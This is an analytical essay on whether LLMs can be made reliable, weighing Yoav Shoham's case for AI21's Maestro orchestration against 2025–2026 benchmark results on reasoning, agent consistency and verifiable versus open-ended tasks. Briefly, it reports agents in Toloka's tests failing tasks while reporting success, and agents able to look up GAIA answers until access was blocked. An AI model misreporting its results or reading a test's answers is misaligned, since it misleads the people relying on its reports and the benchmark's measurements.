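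AI21's own measurements show modest gains. Maestro raised GPT-4o's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from about 85 to 91.9 per cent, according to Learn Prompting's *AI21 Labs Introduced Maestro*. That removes almost half the errors. On FRAMES, which asks questions that draw on several documents, Maestro scored 75 per cent, against 69 per cent for an OpenAI product and 59 per cent for another common method. It still got a quarter of the questions wrong, and Shoham thinks an error rate of 5 per cent is fatal in this business.

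AI21 also advertised accuracy gains of "up to 50%" on complex tasks, according to Globes' *AI21 launches Maestro planning and orchestration system*. Accuracy of 85 per cent cannot rise by half, so the figure must either apply to much harder tasks or measure the reduction in errors.

Avraham, an AI21 developer, later found a flaw in one of Maestro's own checks. His *All that glitters* describes an experiment in which an LLM judged code that AI agents had written to fix software problems. The judge rated short, clean solutions that resembled the official answers above less polished ones that worked. He first suspected that the official answers had been in the judge's training data, but the preference persisted on a newer set of problems. Shoham complains that LLMs' wrong answers are persuasive, and here such answers misled the LLM judging them. Running the code would have shown which solutions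 worked.

### What other tests found

The clearest support for Shoham's position is a result NVIDIA reported in 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and 100 per cent as part of NVIDIA's agent system. The system controls what information the model gets, keeps track of progress and helps the model recover from failures. NVIDIA has invested in AI21 and sells the chips that such systems run on, but the improvement is far too large to dismiss for that reason. However, the game itself shows whether a move worked, a signal that a law firm doesn't get from a contract.

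Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, tested an orchestrator, software that decides which model, tool or check to run at each step. They deliberately caused faults in 100 tasks, including tool timeouts and outdated information. The orchestrator diagnosed the type of fault, chose a matching repair and checked the result. It completed 98.8 per cent of tasks, against 94.5 per cent for a system that just tried again and 93.8 per cent for one that made a new plan from scratch. Its lead was larger when only one recovery attempt was allowed, at 94.0 per cent against 85.3 and 88.2 per cent respectively.

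So diagnosing a fault works better than blindly retrying, at least for the kinds of faults the designers expected. The main experiment used simulated tools that behaved predictably, and Babu and Agrawal chose both the faults and the repairs. They included some wrong but plausible outputs, and their checker caught them all, but this is little evidence that it would catch plausible errors nobody had planned.

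Atlassian, which makes office software, moved in the opposite direction with its AI assistant, Rovo. Rovo used to divide work among several specialised agents because earlier models handled long documents and long lists of tools poorly. Newer models could handle both, and dividing the work now deprived them of context, so Atlassian replaced the agents with one model working in a single loop. It measured an 8.5 per cent improvement in answer quality on a set of hard queries and 23 per cent on tasks in Confluence, its document product.

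Rovo still searches documents and uses tools, so this is not a return to using the model alone. But it shows that one part of Shoham's remedy can stay useful longer than another. Software that compensates for a model's weakness becomes a burden once the weakness is gone, but however good the model gets, software remains useful for supplying what the model cannot have, such as today's bank balance or an independent check.

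The distinction between the model and the software around it is also becoming less clear. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025), researchers at Sakana AI trained a language model to coordinate other models by rewarding it when the final result was good. The trained model set records on science and programming tests. Because this kind of orchestrator is itself an LLM, it can make an LLM's mistakes and needs checking as much as the models it directs.

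### Deployment and Shoham's forecasts

In Fortune, Shoham wrote that only 6 per cent of companies' generative AI projects reach production, citing a study by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. But in AI21 Labs' *Meet Maestro*, the 6 per cent is the share of organisations that have successfully deployed a generative AI application. These two measures can differ widely. If 100 companies each tried 50 projects and six companies launched one each, 6 per cent of companies would have deployed an application, but only 0.12 per cent of projects would have reached production. If every company launched three projects, the figures would be 100 per cent of companies and 6 per cent of projects.

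Neither version supports Shoham's conclusion. In the same article he says that companies always use LLMs as part of a larger system. The projects that failed to launch were therefore already AI systems, so their failure can hardly show that AI systems were what was missing. He could reply that people had built those systems by hand and that AI would soon help to design and run them, but the 6 per cent figure doesn't test that narrower claim.

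Newer figures measure spending plans and leaders' views of their own companies instead. In a 2025 McKinsey survey cited by Sunshine Chen (2025) in *AI21 Labs*, 92 per cent of companies planned to spend more on AI over the next three years, but only 1 per cent of leaders called their company "mature" in its use. A company can run several useful AI products long before its managers would call it mature.

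In February 2025, Shoham predicted that the technology would be ready for a major role in business by the end of that year, and that "mass deployment" would follow sporadic deployment. By his own account, this did not happen on time. In spring 2026 he told Calcalist that a "very large gap" remained between what companies invested in AI and the products they launched. He blamed unreliability, as he had a year earlier. He now expected the gap to narrow over the coming years and said the industry was "still at the beginning".

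His older forecast, that neuro-symbolic AI would advance significantly during 2022, was somewhat more accurate. MRKL appeared that May, but the year's most important AI product was ChatGPT, which launched in November as a language model without a calculator and gained tools later. By 2026 Shoham could describe ChatGPT as a whole system that decides "which model to use or which tool to activate". The simplest form of his idea has become common, though later than he expected.

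### What Shoham sells

Shoham sells the remedy he recommends, and he has applied softer standards to his own products. When Globes asked in 2025 whether AI21's language model, Jamba, ever made mistakes, he answered "almost zero errors" and said that customers had seen almost nothing bizarre, but he gave no count. Under the rules of his own exam, such a claim would need about 5,800 marked answers with no ridiculous ones. In the same interview he said that all models "will always have some degree of inaccuracy", which was his reason for selling Maestro.

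Just over a year later, AI21 stopped selling its models separately because the income was not sustainable, according to Calcalist's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul*. It also stopped developing Jamba, which left Maestro as its only active product line. Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* cites industry estimates that AI21's revenue stayed below 50 million dollars a year, compared with annualized revenue of about 400 million for the French company Mistral and 200 million for Canada's Cohere. The article's sources said Nebius, a cloud computing company, was paying tens of millions of dollars mainly to take over AI21's engineers. AI21 denied that it had been sold and called the deal a commercial partnership.

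Maestro's purpose has also shifted. At launch, AI21 sold it mainly as a fix for inaccuracy. In *Reaching SOTA Without Breaking the Bank*, Morag presents it as a way to search combinations of models and tools for the best trade-offs between accuracy, cost and speed. In June 2026, AI21's blog promoted an "intelligent router" that cuts the cost of running agents, according to Plushcap's *June 2026 Summaries* (2026). Lower cost is easier to demonstrate to customers than fewer rare errors, because they can see it on their next bill.

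When Amnon Shashua left in July, he told ynet that he had really left three or four years earlier and had only recently made it formal. In the spring, Shoham had still described him as involved in both strategy and technology, though less so than the other two founders.

Shoham and Ori Goshen, AI21's remaining founders, gave a joint interview to Globes on 5 November 2026. In the headline, they say they went through five stages of grief in an hour. According to Globes, AI21 had changed its business focus four times. They spoke about their mistakes, a healthy parting from Shashua, and a new product that NVIDIA has embraced.

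AI21's troubles are weak evidence against Shoham's thesis. A company can be right about what customers need and still lose the business to larger rivals. Once OpenAI had built the router, the tools and the checks into ChatGPT, customers had less reason to buy them from anyone else.

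## Whether better models have answered him

Customers would not need Shoham's remedy if the models became dependable on their own. Many people hoped they would in February 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. Shoham wrote in Fortune that month that such models "have value, but ultimately aren't the answer". He suggested calling them "large musing models".

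### How a reasoning model learns

Training starts with an ordinary LLM. Developers give it problems with known answers, let it write many attempts at each one, and score the final results. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights so that chains of steps that ended well become more likely. In a common version, attempt *i* with score *r*ᵢ gets the weight

$$A_i = r_i-\bar r$$

where *r̄* is the average score of all attempts at the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, *r̄* is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training pushes up the probability of the right attempts and pushes down the rest. Over many problems the model learns to write longer chains, try alternatives and go back over its work, because chains like that end in right answers more often.

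Shoham granted that this sometimes works, "especially in well-structured domains such as math", where someone can check the answer definitively. He thought users in other domains still had to "prompt and pray". He blamed poor search and an inability to tell sound reasoning from likely text or to match effort to the problem.

The complaint about search is true but weak. If a chain has 1,000 steps and two plausible continuations at each, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible chains, and no method could go through them all. The model only needs to find a good chain often enough, and training and repetition both help with that.

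Repeated attempts help only if something can identify the one that worked. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues in Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* that models like o1 cannot guarantee correct answers, and he recommends pairing them with symbolic checkers. His example is Google's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean and tries again each time the Lean checker rejects one.

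Shoham's charge that models can't separate sound reasoning from "statistically likely prediction" has held up better. Reinforcement learning brings the two closer by making chains of reasoning that lead to right answers more likely. But a chain with two mistakes that cancel out gets the same +0.75 as a flawless one. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count a right answer from an invalid chain as a failure of reasoning, and count it as a success when a system detects a gap in its own argument and declines to answer.

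A model that could recognise sound reasoning should also have some idea which of its answers are right. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested this by asking AI agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. They calculated how often a success got a higher rating than a failure. Random ratings would score 0.5. On a set of research questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.77 and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash only 0.57, according to Princeton's *Provider: Google*. The newer model was right far more often, but its ratings were only slightly better than random ones at separating right answers from wrong ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.76 on the same questions, so not every model has this weakness.

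The complaint about effort applies less to later models. Developers now let users choose how much a model reasons before it answers, and Rabanser and colleagues found that Gemini models and many Claude models take more actions on harder tasks. The cost is still hard to predict. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of an agent's resource use as e^(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 on the research questions, so its time and costs typically varied by about half their average when it repeated the same task. A company can cap that spending, but some runs will then stop before they finish.

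### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 a paper by Apple researchers seemed to confirm the sceptics' view. The researchers gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs one at a time from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Marcus reports in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that Claude solved the seven-disc puzzle less than 80 per cent of the time and almost never solved the eight-disc one. Giving the model the algorithm did not help.

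Like the long addition in Shoham's 2021 forecast, the puzzle requires following a known procedure for many steps. But small random slips cannot explain this result. Seven discs take 127 moves, so 80 per cent success implies that the model gets each move right about 99.8 per cent of the time. At that rate it should solve the eight-disc puzzle, which takes 255 moves, about 64 per cent of the time. Something else went wrong on the longer puzzle, such as the model losing track of the discs or ceasing to write out every move.

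Marcus acknowledges that many people also fail with eight discs, but he replies that people invented computers for such work and that we should want AI to combine human flexibility with a computer's reliability. This is Shoham's point about the calculator, and it has the same limit, because a model that can run code can solve the puzzle with a short program.

Readers soon posted successes under Marcus's article. One got a correct eight-disc solution from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and another said a model had managed nine discs, but only at off-peak times. A few attempts by readers don't refute an experiment, but the second report shows why the dispute wasn't settled, since the model could solve the puzzle but not reliably.

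### What models could do by late 2026

The case against Shoham is much stronger now than it was in 2025. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, had predicted that models would score 32 per cent by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September, as he recounts in *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026). The Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. No model could have memorised it, and nobody can dismiss it as a right answer from bad reasoning. A trained network can produce sound reasoning, and Shoham's 2021 claim was wrong.

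Models have also improved quickly at longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

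A 50 per cent horizon is a measure of capability, and it can be far from what a business could depend on. METR's original method assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. In a simple version, a model with horizon *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that *h* is 27 hours and that the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a fifth as long, or 5.4 hours. Then β is about 0.86. The same curve gives 99 per cent success only for tasks of about eight minutes, and 99.95 per cent, roughly what Shoham's exam demands if every failure counts as ridiculous, for tasks of about 14 seconds.

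The last two figures show how quickly the horizon shrinks as the standard rises, but they are not predictions. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested the assumption behind the curve on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that it fails for short tasks. Tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Recent progress therefore looks more impressive, because the best models were already past that easier range by March 2025.

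The horizon also does not show whether failures are random. A model that always completes half of the 27-hour tasks and never the other half has the same horizon as one that completes each task half the time, though the first is much more useful.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

Researchers use two different measures of success over repeated runs. If a model has a probability *p* of completing a task, its chances over *k* independent runs are

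$$\text{at least one success}=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad \text{all successes}=p^k$$

If *p* is 0.9, a model run five times succeeds at least once 99.999 per cent of the time, but succeeds every time only 59 per cent of the time. The first figure matters to a mathematician looking for a proof, while the second matters to a bank that processes the same kind of request all day.

The most thorough study of the second kind is by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton. They tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

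The group ran each agent five times on each task. It also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. Twelve metrics cover consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety. An overall reliability score averages the first three but leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

For each task, outcome consistency depends on the share *p̂* of runs that succeeded:

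$$C=(2\hat p-1)^2$$

A task scores 1 if it is always or never solved, 0 if it is solved half the time, and 0.64 if it is solved 90 per cent of the time. Using five runs slightly overstates an unsteady agent's score. An agent with a true success rate of 90 per cent will often succeed all five times, so its expected score is 0.71 rather than 0.64. An earlier version of the formula understated scores by giving zero to any task with mixed results. The group corrected it after four readers spotted the mistake, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

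Across both benchmarks, average accuracy ranged from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent, but reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. The table shows six of the models, with figures from Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA*, *Agent: GPT-5.5* and *Claude 3 Haiku*, and from the page on Google's models.

| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.69 | 20.5% | 0.70 |
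| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.74 | 59.0% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.79 | 79.5% | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |

These figures exaggerate the contrast, because the two scales differ. An agent that rates its confidence at 50 per cent every time gets 0.75 for predictability, even though that rating doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and almost all agents score above 0.8 for robustness. A weak agent can also score well on consistency by failing every time. Claude 3 Haiku's outcome consistency on GAIA is 0.84, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash's, although Gemini 3.5 Flash gets six times as many answers right.

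A fairer comparison is the share of the remaining shortfall that each generation removed. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the error rate on GAIA fell from 47.5 to 20.8 per cent, a drop of 56 per cent. The distance from perfect reliability fell from 0.22 to 0.16, a drop of 27 per cent. In this comparison, reliability improved about half as fast as accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

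The details partly support Shoham. Rewording a request without changing its meaning still makes some agents perform worse, although most handle broken tools well. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, but they improved less in reliability than in accuracy. Results varied even with random sampling turned off. Tiny numerical differences that depend on server load can change one token and then everything after it.

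The study has limits. The group used only 26 airline tasks, tried only one software set-up per benchmark, and had an LLM judge the safety violations. Some agents could also find GAIA's answers in a file or on public websites until the group blocked access to them for the final version. The newest models tested are at least one generation behind the best available in December 2026.

Toloka, which sells data and testing to AI developers, found a similar shortfall on routine office tasks. In *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, the best of 18 models, GPT-5.5, completed 52 per cent of tasks on all five attempts. Half of the models did so for less than a third. For most failures, a retry produced the same wrong answer, and models from rival companies often failed the same task in the same way while reporting success.

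If that holds more widely, it is a problem for Shoham, because random sampling cannot explain a mistake that a model repeats every time. Toloka attributes such mistakes to agents not understanding what counts as correct under a particular company's policy. This fits his claim about understanding better than his claim about probability. Repeated mistakes also make his remedy harder to apply, since a second model may share them.

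### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45 per cent of the manuscripts included proof code that a computer can check.

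Shoham's critics can point out that a model made progress on 372 research problems, most of which needed only one prompt. Three withdrawals in 722 is a rate of 0.4 per cent. Human mathematicians also make sign errors, and many would be happy with that rate.

If a sign error counts as ridiculous, Shoham can point out that the same 0.4 per cent is about eight times the cap in his exam, though in research mathematics it probably shouldn't count. His better argument is that nobody could have read 722 manuscripts in a day, so the three errors are only the ones people found right away. About 400 of the papers had no checkable code, so human readers have to find any mistakes in them. Lean would reject a step with a wrong sign, but to a reader in the middle of a long proof it looks just like a correct one.

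The manuscripts also come only from the roughly 9 per cent of problems on which the model made publishable progress. OpenAI lost little beyond computing time on the failures, but an insurer can't discard 91 per cent of its claims. The release is therefore excellent evidence of what the model can do, but a weak guide to how often it would be right on a task that somebody else chose.

### Tasks without an answer key

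Mathematics and programming suit AI because a computer can often check the result, both in training and in use. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between such verifiable tasks and open-ended ones. Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on the Princeton study, so the two sources are not independent.

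METR's November tests found the same gap. The organisation asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet they usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, and they were also improving on the hard-to-score tasks.

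Work inside AI companies seems to fall on the difficult side of the gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths at 80 per cent success. Estimates of METR's horizon based on benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Differences in how each company defines a task may explain part of this, but probably not all of it.

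The nearest test to Shoham's financial analyst is a benchmark of 101 tasks in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* reports that the best agent, OpenAI's Astra running in its Codex software, passed 15.8 per cent of the tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 7.9 per cent. Snorkel AI sells data for training and testing AI and, as the title suggests, chose benchmarks that models still fail. Even so, the successors of models that Shoham criticised in 2025 for this kind of work fail most of these tasks.

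Training a model to forecast next year's revenue is harder than training it to build a spreadsheet, because an expert can check a spreadsheet's formulas the same afternoon. The forecast can't be scored for a year, and even then a single result can't show whether it came from good reasoning or luck.
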